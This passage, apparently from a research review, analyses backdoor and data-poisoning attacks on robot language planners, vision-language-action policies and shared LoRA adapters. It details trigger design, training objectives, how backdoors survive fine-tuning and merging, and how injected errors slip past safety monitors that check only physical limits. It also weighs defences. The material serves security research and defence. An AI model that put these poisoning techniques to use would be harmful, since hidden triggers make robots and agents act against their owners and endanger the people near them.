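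Even a 2.5% rate could help a defender. An integrator could add a different nonsense word to each of 100 harmless requests and check the plans for dangerous steps. If each trial had an independent 2.5% chance of exposing the backdoor, the chance of at least one exposure would be 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. The trials may well not be independent, and Al Nahian and colleagues didn't test this as a defence. But it takes almost no effort to try and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

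### Clean plans, simulation and the physical arm

Because a plan without harmful steps can still fail, Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, with 65 to 128 trials per task, and compared a clean soft prompt with a poisoned one. With the poisoned prompt, the average success rate on ordinary requests rose from 53.2% to 56.8% for GPT2-Large and from 68.8% to 70.7% for Llama-2-7B. They report a rise from 37.4% to 44.5% for GPT-J-6B, although the six clean results they list average 32.9%.

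Success rates on some individual tasks changed greatly, which the averages do not show. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Neither change is plausibly due to chance in the trials. Since the changes go in both directions, they may reflect ordinary differences between training runs rather than an effect of the backdoor. An integrator who relied on the computer task would notice the poor result but would have no particular reason to blame an attacker.

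When the requests contained a trigger, the simulated robot carried out the harmful behaviour every time in all six tasks.

The physical test was a single demonstration, so it has no success rate. The robot was a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a camera overhead and a toy knife, toy fruit and a plastic hand on the table. It received a request to serve an apple, followed by a two-letter trigger. The plan was normal until the last step, which was to cut the hand instead of the apple. This shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but not how often it would do so on a cluttered table or if it first had to find the knife.

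MuTRAP poisons a plan made of words and still affects the arm. This is consistent with the Purdue result because the robot executes the plan's steps, each of which pairs a permitted action with an object in a fixed format. Al Nahian and colleagues describe no later stage in which a model rereads the user's request and writes a new command. The plan therefore plays the same role as the JSON record in the robot car, and both experiments support the same conclusion about where a backdoor has to act.

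Al Nahian and colleagues discuss possible defences against MuTRAP but don't test any in their experiments. Hiding parts of a request to see whether the plan changes could reveal a trigger, but the check would have to run on every request because there are several triggers. Pruning suspicious parameters might destroy the soft prompt's useful skill along with the backdoor, because the file is so small. They conclude, plausibly but without testing, that existing defences don't readily stop the attack. According to Popular Science, the same team has built a checker called PROTEA, which reviews a plan step by step as the scene changes.

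Because the central model is frozen, deleting the soft prompt removes the backdoor completely. The integrator then has to train a new soft prompt, and if the dataset was poisoned, training on the same data would bring the backdoor back.

### Getting the trigger to the planner

The two attacks need different things from the attacker, and the largest difference comes after deployment.

| | Adapter for the robot car | MuTRAP |
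|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file | LoRA adapter | Soft prompt |
| Access before deployment | Trains and uploads the adapter | Supplies the training data or controls the training |
| Access after deployment | None | Can add words to requests |
| Trigger | An ordinary name for the robot | One of several optimised strings |
| Malicious action | Left turn | Harmful steps in a household plan |
| Physical test | Included in the reported results | One demonstration |
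| Defence tested | Second language model | None |

The adapter attack is more realistic in that the attacker never has to approach the robot. But an attacker who relies on users to say the trigger has to decide how common it should be. If users say the phrase in one of every 20 commands, an integrator who tries 100 ordinary commands will almost certainly set off the backdoor. If they say it in one of every 10,000, the integrator has a 99% chance of missing it in the same test. At that lower rate, users of 1,000 robots that each receive 50 commands a day would still say it about five times a day. A rare but natural phrase is therefore better suited to causing occasional accidents in a large fleet than to attacking one particular robot. Xie and Wei-Kocsis did not measure how often real users say their trigger.

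MuTRAP's optimised strings avoid accidental discovery, but the attacker has to get one into a request, perhaps by speaking to the robot or tampering with the app that sends its instructions. The string may not reach the planner intact, because speech-recognition software might turn a meaningless string into a real word or another module might rewrite the request. Someone who can give the robot instructions might not need a backdoor, although a direct order to hurt somebody would be more conspicuous and the model might refuse it.

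In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) used LoRA fine-tuning to plant backdoors, which the surveys call BALD, in language models for driving and household tasks. Trigger words worked almost every time, but the attacker had to break into the running system to alter its input. The researchers therefore also trained models to respond to a situation, such as a particular object at the roadside. These attacks succeeded less often, 65% to 90% of the time, but the attacker only had to arrange the scene, which the perception system then described to the planner.

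A trigger can also come from the robot's own behaviour. In the attack by Obidov and colleagues, a particular sequence of three past movements sets off the emergency stop. The attacker is the company that supplies the controller, and it hides the backdoor as a rule in the model's written instructions rather than in an adapter. The attack worked in 10 out of 10 trials in nearly every simulated setting. However, the experimenters inserted the sequence into the robot's movement record, so the results don't show how often it would arise naturally. They also counted the attack as successful whenever the robot failed to leave the room within four minutes, and in some settings it failed in one or two of ten trials even without the trigger.

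*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates at a chosen turn in a dialogue, whatever the user says. Its attack success rate averaged 99.52% across four families of open language models. The tests used chat models rather than robots, but a robot planner that keeps a running conversation with its user could also reach the chosen turn. Filtering strange words out of requests would not prevent the attack, because the user doesn't have to say anything unusual to trigger it.

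## Experiments that plant backdoors inside vision-language-action policies

A VLA model doesn't write out a plan or a command record, so no other program can reread the user's request and undo a backdoor's effect. The trigger enters through the camera or the instruction, and its influence must pass through the network to the action head. An attacker can alter the vision encoder, projector, language backbone or action head. The choice matters because users commonly fine-tune a downloaded policy for their own robot, and fine-tuning changes some components much more than others. If it overwrites the component that carries the backdoor, the user removes the backdoor without knowing it was there.

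Most of the experiments use four ten-task suites from LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. Three suites vary the scene layout (Spatial), the objects (Object) or the goal (Goal), and the fourth, LIBERO-10, has longer tasks.

### Hiding a trigger in the vision component

The attacker in *BadVLA* (2025) is an outside company that a robot developer pays to train a policy. The company controls the data, the loss and the order of training. It trains the model in two stages, then hands over the finished model.

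In the first stage, the attacker freezes everything except the perception component. For OpenVLA, the experimenters trained only the projector, which links the vision encoder to the language backbone, using a LoRA of rank 4 and 3,000 training steps. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker minimises

E‖p(x) − p₀(x)‖² − α · E‖p(τ(x)) − p(x)‖²

Here p(x) is the perception component's output for an ordinary input x, p₀(x) is the output of an untouched copy, and τ(x) is the same input with the trigger added. The first term keeps ordinary outputs close to the original ones. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes the outputs for triggered and ordinary images apart, and α sets the term's weight. This stage lowered the cosine similarity between the two outputs from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

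In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception component and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations for 30,000 steps. The language backbone and action head learn to turn ordinary features into correct movements. When the trigger appears later, they receive features unlike any in their training. The arm typically starts in the right direction, then drifts off its path and fails to grasp the object.

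Unlike the standard backdoor objective, this one omits y*, the output the attacker wants, so the attacker can make the robot fail but can't choose how it fails.

The experimenters removed one ingredient at a time to see what each contributed. The averages over the four LIBERO suites show why clean performance holds:

- With both stages complete, the policy succeeded in 95.9% of ordinary trials, against 96.7% for an unpoisoned one, and the ASR was 98.8%.
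- Without the term that keeps ordinary outputs close to the original, clean performance fell to 74.2%.
- Without the term that separates triggered outputs, clean performance was 92.1%, but the ASR was only 1.2%.
- Without the second stage, the policy failed every task, with or without the trigger.

The first stage therefore damages the policy badly, even though its loss is meant to preserve ordinary outputs. Clean training then repairs the damage by fitting the rest of the model to the altered perception component.

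The ASR here measures lost performance. The experimenters calculate it as

ASR = (1 − S_trigger / S⁰_trigger) × (S_clean / S⁰_clean)

and cap it at 100%. S is the backdoored model's task success rate and S⁰ is the unpoisoned model's, with and without the trigger. Dividing by the unpoisoned model's rate stops ordinary failures from counting as successful attacks. But the formula gives the same score to an arm that stops harmlessly and an arm that throws the cup.

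### What survives a user's fine-tuning

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents INFUSE, an attack in which the publisher of a base policy plants a backdoor before release and has no access to anything afterwards. The backdoor must survive later training, because users will fine-tune the policy on data that the publisher never sees. A backdoor in a finished policy doesn't face this problem if the customer installs the policy without training it further.

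The attacker first needs to know which components users will leave nearly unchanged. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and compared each component before and after, using three measures:

- **Size of the change:** the average absolute difference between each weight's old and new values.
- **Importance of the change:** the same difference, multiplied by the square root of the weight's average squared gradient. A small change counts for more if the model's error is sensitive to that weight.
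- **Effect of the change:** how much the component's outputs for the same inputs differ after fine-tuning, according to a standard similarity measure called CKA.

They put the three measures on a common scale, average them, and select components starting with the most stable. They stop before the selected components account for more than a set share of the total change.

The vision encoder, the projector and the language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the small network that takes the robot's joint positions as input. The attacker freezes the components that change a lot and trains the stable ones on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations. In the poisoned demonstrations, an everyday object such as a blue mug is in view and the arm makes the wrong movements.

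Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor using LIBERO-90, a set of 90 other LIBERO tasks, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a user would. They tested BadVLA the same way. The table gives the ASR after clean fine-tuning, calculated with BadVLA's formula. SpatialVLA and π0.5 are two other open VLA models, and SimplerEnv is a second simulator.

| Test | Model | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
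| LIBERO | OpenVLA | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SimplerEnv | SpatialVLA | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Physical arm | OpenVLA | 79.8% | 36.6% |

On LIBERO, the backdoored OpenVLA's clean performance averaged 95.0%, compared with 96.4% for the normal model. A difference that small would give a user no reason to suspect the base policy.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how the choice of components affects the backdoor. The ASR after fine-tuning was 10.8% when they trained the backdoor into the components that change a lot, and 42.2% when they trained it into the whole model. The stable components contain nearly all of OpenVLA's weights, so whole-model poisoning differs from INFUSE mainly in that it also trains the action head and the joint-position network. The likely explanation is that training places part of the backdoor in these small networks when they are included, and the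 user's fine-tuning then overwrites that part.

The tests don't fully support the claim that INFUSE survives "arbitrary" fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues identified the stable components by fine-tuning on the same four LIBERO suites they later used to test survival. A real attacker would have to guess what users will train on. The SpatialVLA test is a better check because the user's data came from Bridge, a separate collection of robot demonstrations. However, even the normal SpatialVLA model succeeded in fewer than 30% of trials on three of the four tasks, so the trigger could not lower performance much on those tasks.

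The low scores for BadVLA also conflict with the results in the attack's own paper. *BadVLA* took models backdoored on one LIBERO suite and fine-tuned them on each of the other three. The ASR averaged about 93% over the twelve combinations, and the lowest was 71.2%. In that case, the model's clean performance was only 70.0%, against 98.3% for an unpoisoned model. Since 70.0 / 98.3 is 71.2%, the ASR formula implies that the robot failed every triggered trial. In Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO tests with OpenVLA, by contrast, the fine-tuned BadVLA models still completed 54% to 68% of triggered tasks.

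Nobody disputes that BadVLA works before later training. *AttackVLA* tested it on three VLA models, and on average more than 98% of triggered tasks failed in each. The disagreement is about which parts of the model the user trains afterward. BadVLA's backdoor is in the projector, and if later training leaves the projector frozen, as the attack's own second stage does, the separation between triggered and ordinary images stays intact. *BadVLA* doesn't specify which layers were retrained in its retraining test, and Zhou and colleagues object that the attack assumes some control over the user's fine-tuning. Repeating the test with the projector frozen and then unfrozen could settle the question.

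The disagreement also shows that location alone doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive. Zhou and colleagues found the projector to be stable, yet a backdoor there mostly faded in their tests. A small change to the projector may be enough to bring triggered features back into a range that the backbone can handle. INFUSE also trains the backbone to respond to the trigger, so its backdoor may depend less on any one layer.

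Users who try to train a backdoor away with LoRA could produce an adapter that cancels the backdoor's effect, but the backdoor would still be in the frozen base weights and would return if they removed the adapter.

Two other experiments tested whether deliberate clean fine-tuning could remove a backdoor. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, a trigger made the robot complete the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials. That rate fell to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and 73.4% after 5,000. Clean performance also fell over the 5,000 steps, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in attack success probably reflects a general decline in the robot's performance.

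Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, fine-tuned a backdoored sorting policy on three increasing amounts of clean data. The attack still worked in four of five triggered trials with each of the two smaller amounts and in three of five with the largest. The robot sorted the objects correctly in none of the fifteen trials. Five trials per condition are too few to tell whether the largest amount helped.

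### Making the robot do a chosen task

A backdoor that makes a robot fail when it sees a mug is dangerous in some settings, but in others it only makes the robot useless. An attacker who can choose the robot's new task can do more harm, but this is much harder to achieve because the arm has to approach a different object, grasp it, carry it and put it down while the camera supplies new images at every step.

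*AttackVLA* introduces an attack of this kind, BackdoorVLA, which replaces 4% of the training demonstrations with ones in which the arm carries out the attacker's sequence of actions. Each poisoned demonstration has two triggers, an object in the scene and a code word in the instruction. An attack counts as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's whole sequence. The attack success rate on LIBERO averaged 75.4% for OpenVLA, 51.6% for SpatialVLA and 48.2% for π0-fast, a relative of π0.5.

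The last figure is uncertain, because π0-fast averaged 43.2% at the same 4% poisoning rate in the researchers' separate comparison of rates. More poisoned data also didn't always raise the ASR in that comparison. On OpenVLA, the ASR rose from 61.1% with 2% poisoned data to 75.4% with 4%, then hardly changed at 10%. On the long tasks of LIBERO-10, the ASR averaged only 28.1% across the three models, which the researchers attribute to varied tasks with few demonstrations each.

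The code word alone was the most effective trigger, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 66.7% across the three models, compared with 58.4% for the word and object together and 46.2% for the object alone. The gap between the word and the object was widest for OpenVLA on the Goal suite, where the word worked in every trial and the object in 5.3% of trials. Tasks in that suite differ mainly in what the instruction asks for, so the model may have learned to infer its goal from the words and give little weight to an extra object.

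However, a code word is harder for an attacker to deliver than an object. Requiring both makes accidental discovery less likely, since a tester would have to use the right word while the right object was in view. The object's shape mattered little. On the Object suite, a cup and a wine bottle each gave an ASR of 100%, and a popcorn container gave 98.9%.

The researchers also tested LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the Object suite, and they plot the results without listing the values. Both the ASR and clean performance rose with rank, and they chose 32 as the default. An integrator therefore can't expect to find a rank high enough for the useful skill but too low for the backdoor. A low rank isn't proof of safety either, since BadVLA's first stage used rank 4, and making a robot fail seems to need less capacity than teaching it a second task.

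### One poisoned demonstration in a hundred

An outside data supplier may not be able to provide even 4% of a training set. The attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* poisons 1%, which is five of 500 demonstrations for the Spatial suite. It aims to make the robot pick up a particular object whenever that object is in view and put it somewhere else, whatever the instruction says.

With so few poisoned examples, ordinary training teaches the backdoor poorly. Clean demonstrations drive nearly every update, and these updates often weaken the backdoor. When a single adapter was trained on the mixed data, the clean and poisoned updates conflicted 68% of the time.

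The attacker deals with this in two stages. In the first, the attacker keeps the policy frozen and uses a differentiable 3D renderer to adjust the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position until the policy attends to the object and its outputs shift towards the target movements. In the second, the attacker trains two LoRA adapters in sequence. Both are active throughout, but clean demonstrations update only the first adapter and poisoned demonstrations only the second. The attacker also corrects updates that would harm clean performance and rescales parts of the second adapter.

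The attacker then folds both adapters into the policy:

W′ = (I + T)(W + C)

W is an original weight matrix, C is the change from the clean adapter, T is the change from the trigger adapter, and I is the identity matrix. The victim receives W′, an ordinary matrix from which nobody can simply remove the trigger adapter.

The robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered trials, averaged over four VLA models and the four LIBERO suites. Two earlier targeted attacks, including BackdoorVLA, reached at most 15.5% with the same 1% of poisoned data. Clean performance fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points, though the clean baselines come from other publications whose test procedures may differ.

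Most of the gain came from optimising the trigger object. In tests on the Spatial suite with OpenVLA-OFT, the successor recipe from OpenVLA's developers, the full method had a target success rate of 86.4%. The rate fell to 20.4% with an unoptimised object, and to 68.8% with the optimised object and a single adapter trained on mixed data.

These experiments also show that a failure-based ASR can overstate an attacker's control. On the Goal suite, GoBA, the other earlier attack, made OpenVLA-OFT fail its instructed task in 94.2% of triggered trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. On the Spatial suite, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object under every attack. Under GoBA it often lifted the object but didn't release it properly, and under BackdoorVLA it often released the object without placing it stably.

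### Results on physical arms

Four of the studies include trials on real robots. Their success measures differ, so the last column of the table is not a ranking.

| Study | Robot and policy | Clean performance | What counted as a successful attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Franka arm, OpenVLA | 28.3% (normal model 29.3%) | Loss of task success, by BadVLA's formula | 79.8% |
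| *AttackVLA* | Franka arm, π0-fast | 60% | Robot completes the attacker's task | 50% |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | PiPER arm, π0.5 | 60.0% (clean model 62.5%) | Robot completes the attacker's task | 57.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | FANUC and xArm 6, policy without language input | 37 of 40 trials | Robot makes the attacker's chosen error | 36 of 40 trials |

The 79.8% in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the robot often failed even without the trigger. When Zhou and colleagues told the arm to knock an object over, the backdoored model succeeded in 44% of trials without the blue mug and 8% with it. The normal model's rates were 46% and 45%. For this task, the formula gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6%. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the arm failed more than half the time without it, and clean performance on the other two tasks was only 23% and 18%. Observers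 could blame a triggered failure on the robot's general unreliability, but its owner would probably not deploy a robot that failed so often.

The two targeted attacks give stronger evidence of control. In tests of 200 trials, *AttackVLA*'s robot arm carried out the attacker's sequence nearly as reliably as its normal tasks. In one version, it picked up a piece of toy food and put it in the bin. TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the gripper open, stopped the arm in only 20% of physical trials, after succeeding more than 90% of the time with the same model in simulation. High success rates in simulation are therefore a poor guide to results on a physical arm.

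*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four physical tasks. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials (57.5%) and failed its instructed task in 72. With 80 trials, the true rate of completing the attacker's task could plausibly be between about 47% and 68%. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 40% to 70%, but each is based on only 20 trials.

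Zhang and colleagues used two commercial robot arms and a policy that maps camera images to movements without a language instruction, so it isn't a VLA model. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set. In one task, the robot sorts screws by colour, and it drops a black screw while lifting it if the trigger is present. The trigger is an object that might be found in a factory. In the other task, the robot drops a piece of solder wire. They don't report how a policy trained without the poisoned demonstrations performs, so the poisoning's effect on performance without the trigger is unknown.

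Industrial controllers reject movements that exceed limits on speed, torque or joint position. Zhang and colleagues designed the errors to stay within those limits. Opening the gripper a few seconds early is an ordinary movement, so a safety monitor that checks only physical limits would not block it. They had more success with a filter that blanks out suspicious parts of the background before the policy receives the image, and the robot completed all five triggered trials with it on. The filter relies on the trigger being away from the objects the robot is handling, but an attacker could put the trigger on one of those objects.

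### Poisoning through a world model

In the data-poisoning attacks described so far, someone who watched the demonstrations could in principle notice a robot arm doing the wrong thing. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) looked for an attack that this inspection would miss. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, usually as video. Developers increasingly use world models to produce extra training data because recording real demonstrations is slow and expensive.

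Here the attacker supplies demonstrations in which a human operator moves the robot safely and competently. The attacker changes only the video frames, by amounts too small for people to see. A developer who trains a policy directly on this data gets a safe robot, but if the developer first feeds the frames to a world model, the model generates output the attacker has chosen.

The method depends on the type of world model. Some models take a starting image and a written description of a task, and generate a video of a robot doing it. The attacker alters the image so that such a model processes a harmless description as if it were a dangerous one. The model then generates a dangerous demonstration instead of the one the developer requested, and that video enters the training set.

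Other world models predict the next image from an image and a robot action. A policy can practise inside such a model through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The attacker puts a trigger object in the scene and alters the frames so that the model predicts a normal future if the policy picks one particular action, and useless images if it picks any other. The policy learns to pick the attacker's action whenever the trigger object is in view.

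Rathbun and colleagues used the second method to build a working backdoor in a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For VLA models, they offer a proof of concept showing that altered frames can lead a world model to generate dangerous demonstrations. Because direct poisoning has worked before, they expect a VLA model trained on these demonstrations to become dangerous. That is reasonable, but a developer might discard strange-looking videos or mix them with so many good ones that the model never learns the backdoor.

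World models were easier to manipulate when the written description was vague or the scene was unfamiliar. Developers can write more precise descriptions, but they have less control over the scene, because the attacker records the data and can pick unfamiliar objects. The attacker also needs the world model's weights to calculate the changes. These will often be available, because training a leading world model takes thousands of graphics processors and most developers will use a public one.

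### Poisoned data or a poisoned part

Many of these papers present their results as a warning about the robot supply chain, but their attackers supply very different things, so the table sorts the attacks by what the victim receives.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the victim receives | Does the experiment test a shared model or adapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | The base policy before release | A base policy to fine-tune | Yes, a base policy |
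| BadVLA | The whole training process | A finished policy | By implication |
| 1% attack | Some demonstrations, the trigger's design and the training process | A finished policy | By implication |
| BackdoorVLA | Some demonstrations | A dataset | By implication, since training produces an adapter |
| Industrial-arm attack | Some demonstrations | A dataset | No |
| World-model attack | Video frames in some demonstrations | A dataset | No, the world model is shared but unaltered |

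Only INFUSE directly tests what happens when a victim builds on a compromised component. That component is a whole base policy, so the result is most relevant to a developer who downloads a base model from an unfamiliar publisher.

The 1% attack requires more control over training than its title suggests. A data supplier could contribute five demonstrations, but couldn't make the developer train two adapters and send each demonstration to the right one. The 68.8% result with a single adapter is closer to what such a supplier might achieve. The supplier would still need a copy of the base policy to optimise the trigger, but a copy is easy to get if the model is open.

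None of the six studies tests a VLA adapter that one person uploads and another downloads and attaches to their own base model. *BadVLA* and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* use LoRA to train with less compute, and the victim never handles an adapter file. The closest experiment with a downloaded adapter is Xie and Wei-Kocsis's attack on a robot car, in which the adapter modified a language-model planner.

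If an integrator uses an adapter with the same base model and scaling factor that the attacker used, the policy is mathematically the same one that the attacker trained. BackdoorVLA's results with LoRA should therefore carry over to someone who downloads the adapter and uses it unchanged, provided the file includes any other layers that the training altered.

Even the 1% attack could probably be shared as a LoRA adapter. Subtracting W from the formula for W′ leaves C + T(W + C). If each adapter has rank r, both terms have rank at most r, so their sum has rank at most 2r. An ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 2r could therefore store the whole change to the weight matrices. A user could later remove that adapter, which isn't possible with the finished policy in the experiment.

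The backdoor is less certain to work if the integrator halves the adapter's scaling factor, trains the adapter further on their own demonstrations, attaches it to a newer version of the base model or merges it with other people's adapters. INFUSE shows that a backdoor can survive further training when the attacker prepares the base model for it, but this doesn't establish that one in a small adapter would survive, because training the adapter further changes the matrices that contain the backdoor.

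## Experiments on merging and reusing backdoored adapters

Researchers have tested what happens to backdoors when someone rescales an adapter, merges it, trains it further or attaches it to a different version of the base model. Most of these experiments used text-generating language models rather than robot policies.

### What adding adapters does to a backdoor

Merging adds each adapter's correction BA, multiplied by a scale s, to the base model's weights, so a backdoor in one adapter is still part of the sum. The backdoor can stop working if that adapter's scale is too small or if the other adapters shift the model's output in the opposite direction.

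Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot's planner scores each possible action and picks the one with the highest score. When the trigger is in view, the correct action would lead the attacker's action by 4 points without the backdoor. At full strength, the backdoor adds 6 points to the attacker's action.

| Scale of the backdoored adapter | Points added to the attacker's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
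| 1 | 6 | Attacker's action wins by 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | Attacker's action wins by 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | Correct action wins by 1 |

The backdoor works only at scales above 4/6, or about 0.67. Averaging two adapters gives each a scale of 0.5, which would disable this backdoor, but adding both at full strength might not. The second adapter can also affect the result by changing the correct action's lead. If it raises the lead from 4 points to 7, the backdoor fails even at full strength, and if it lowers the lead to 2, the backdoor works at a scale of 0.5.

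This example assumes linearity, so half the scale gives half the points. That is true of a single matrix, because (sBA)x is s times BAx. A real network has non-linear operations between its many layers, so the effect on the final scores can be larger or smaller than a proportional change would give.

The merging software can also change the result. Some settings add the A matrices together and the B matrices together before multiplying them:

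(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms mix the adapters in a way that neither uploader trained. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) avoided these terms in *LoRATK* by using a setting in Hugging Face's adapter library that joins the matrices end to end and gives the exact sum.

### One backdoor, many useful adapters

The attacker in *LoRATK* trains one adapter that contains only a backdoor. They then download useful adapters that other people have shared, merge the backdoor into each one and upload the results. The attacker needs the base model and a small dataset for the backdoor, but doesn't need the useful adapters' training data or have to retrain them.

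How well a backdoor adapter merges with a useful one depends partly on which layers each changes. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. LoRA can change either kind or both. If the useful adapter changes only attention layers and the backdoor adapter changes only feed-forward layers, no matrix receives both changes. The adapters still influence each other indirectly, because each layer passes its output to the next.

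A backdoor seems to depend more on the feed-forward layers than on the attention layers. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor into both kinds of layer and then removed parts of the adapter. Removing the feed-forward part cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, while removing any one of the attention matrices made no difference. *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported a smaller effect. Removing the feed-forward part of a mathematics adapter cut the success rate of one backdoor from 92.5% to 35%, and the adapter remained as good at mathematics.

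The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three backdoors and five choices of which matrices the useful adapter changed. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, reply with hostility or refuse to help. "Same layers" means the backdoor adapter changed the same matrices as the useful one.

| Skill | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy, feed-forward only | ASR, feed-forward only | Accuracy, same layers | ASR, same layers |
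|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% | 85.9% | 55.3% |
| Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% | 60.2% | 84.8% |
| Programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 18.6% | 96.4% |

The feed-forward backdoor survived merging in every row, but it sometimes damaged the useful skill. The programming adapter lost a fifth of its accuracy, which a careful user might notice. The commonsense average also obscures one large drop. When the useful adapter changed only the "query" and "key" attention matrices, adding the refusal backdoor cut accuracy from 86.7% to 57.6%. On Mistral 7B, programming accuracy fell from 34.3% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between methods may be noise.

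The attack also worked on useful adapters that changed every kind of layer, so separating the layers can't be the whole explanation. In those cases, the attacker raised the backdoor adapter's scale to 1.5, and the attack success rate on commonsense questions was 95.0% with almost no loss of accuracy. This result is relevant to robots because OpenVLA's developers put their adapters on all of the model's linear layers.

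Training a downloaded adapter further on the backdoor data instead gave an ASR of 99.8% but cut commonsense accuracy to 41.3%. *JailbreakLoRA*, a 2026 paper on shared adapters, likewise states that attack and task objectives tend to interfere with each other during training. Training the two adapters separately avoids this conflict, but the programming results show that some of it can return when the adapters are added together.

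### How much dilution a backdoor can take

Liu and colleagues also varied the two scales, which gives a direct test of the toy example.

| Scale of useful adapter | Scale of backdoor adapter | Accuracy, feed-forward only | ASR, feed-forward only | Accuracy, same layers | ASR, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 86.7% | 66.6% | 86.6% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 84.9% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 45.1% |
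| 1 | 1.5 | 70.6% | 71.0% | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 64.8% | 63.7% | 62.9% | 61.7% |

Halving both scales weakened the feed-forward backdoor but didn't eliminate it. The toy example is consistent with this if the correct answer's lead varies between inputs, since a half-strength backdoor can overcome that lead only when it is small.

The last two rows don't fit the toy example, where a stronger backdoor adapter wins more often. Above a scale of 1, the feed-forward backdoor became less reliable and accuracy fell sharply, probably because such large changes push the network outside the range in which it works properly. An integrator therefore can't calculate a safe scale from a formula and has to test the merged model at the scale they will use.

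In most of these tests, the attacker does the merging and can choose favourable scales. The attack is harder when an integrator merges the finished adapter with something else. The closest test to this situation used a "safety adapter" that other researchers had designed to make models less toxic. Liu and colleagues gave the backdoored adapter a scale of 0.6 and the safety adapter 0.4. The ASR fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for the medical adapter and from 99.6% to 98.5% for the programming adapter. But each triggered request in this test contained three trigger phrases, so a single phrase might have been less reliable.

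A backdoor's output also affects how well it survives merging. At first, two of the three backdoors always produced the same sentence. They worked almost perfectly on their own, but when the researchers merged them with adapters that changed the same layers, one succeeded 0.6% of the time and the other 7.2%. When the researchers varied the wording of the malicious replies in the training data, the rates rose to 27.6% and 41.5%. They suspect that fixed replies merge badly because language models rarely train on constant outputs. If so, a backdoor that always produces the same robot command, such as the left turn in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's robot car, may be easier to weaken by merging than the main results suggest.

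### Training a backdoor to survive addition

*The Philosopher’s Stone*, which Dong, Xue and colleagues presented at a network-security conference in 2025, describes two ways of making a malicious adapter. The methods differ in what data the attacker has.

In POLISHED, the attacker has a dataset for the skill that users want. They add triggers and malicious content to some examples, then ask a stronger language model to rewrite those examples so the additions read naturally. The adapter is then trained on the resulting dataset.

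In FUSION, the attacker doesn't have such a dataset and starts from somebody else's adapter. They first train a separate, "over-poisoned" adapter on unrelated instructions. On ordinary examples, training rewards the whole correct answer, but on triggered examples it rewards only the attacker's text and ignores the rest of the answer. This links the trigger to the attacker's text very strongly in few training steps. The attacker then adds the two adapters:

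Δ_final = Δ_over-poisoned + Δ_useful

On its own, the over-poisoned adapter may produce the attacker's text even without the trigger. Adding the useful adapter suppresses these mistakes. In the toy example, the over-poisoned adapter might add 20 points when the trigger is present and 2 when it is absent. The 2 points are too few to overcome a lead of 4, so the backdoor stays inactive on ordinary inputs. When the trigger is present, the adapter still adds 10 points at half strength, which is enough to produce the attacker's text.

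Dong and colleagues tested this by combining malicious adapters with four fine-tuned versions of the LLaMA language model. The table gives the share of triggered requests that produced the attacker's web link, averaged over the four versions. In every case, 30% of the training examples contained the backdoor.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 0.3% | 26.5% | 59.4% |
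| POLISHED | 59.8% | 60.7% | 84.5% |
| FUSION | 94.0% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

Ordinary poisoning could reach almost 100% on the original LLaMA model, so combining the adapter with other people's fine-tuning removed much of its effect. An integrator can't rely on this, because FUSION's backdoor mostly survived the same combination. The averages also combine very different results from individual versions. With ordinary poisoning at 33 billion parameters, the rate was 91.7% on one version and 26.5% on another.

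### An agent with a terminal, but no robot

The main case study in *The Philosopher's Stone* used a software agent on a computer, which combined a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model with LangChain, a framework that lets a language model run programs. When a user asked it to install a common code editor, the backdoored agent downloaded and ran the attacker's script instead. The researchers used a harmless script that printed a greeting. The paper mentions robots controlled by a language model as a possible target, and the case study is sometimes misread as an attack on one.

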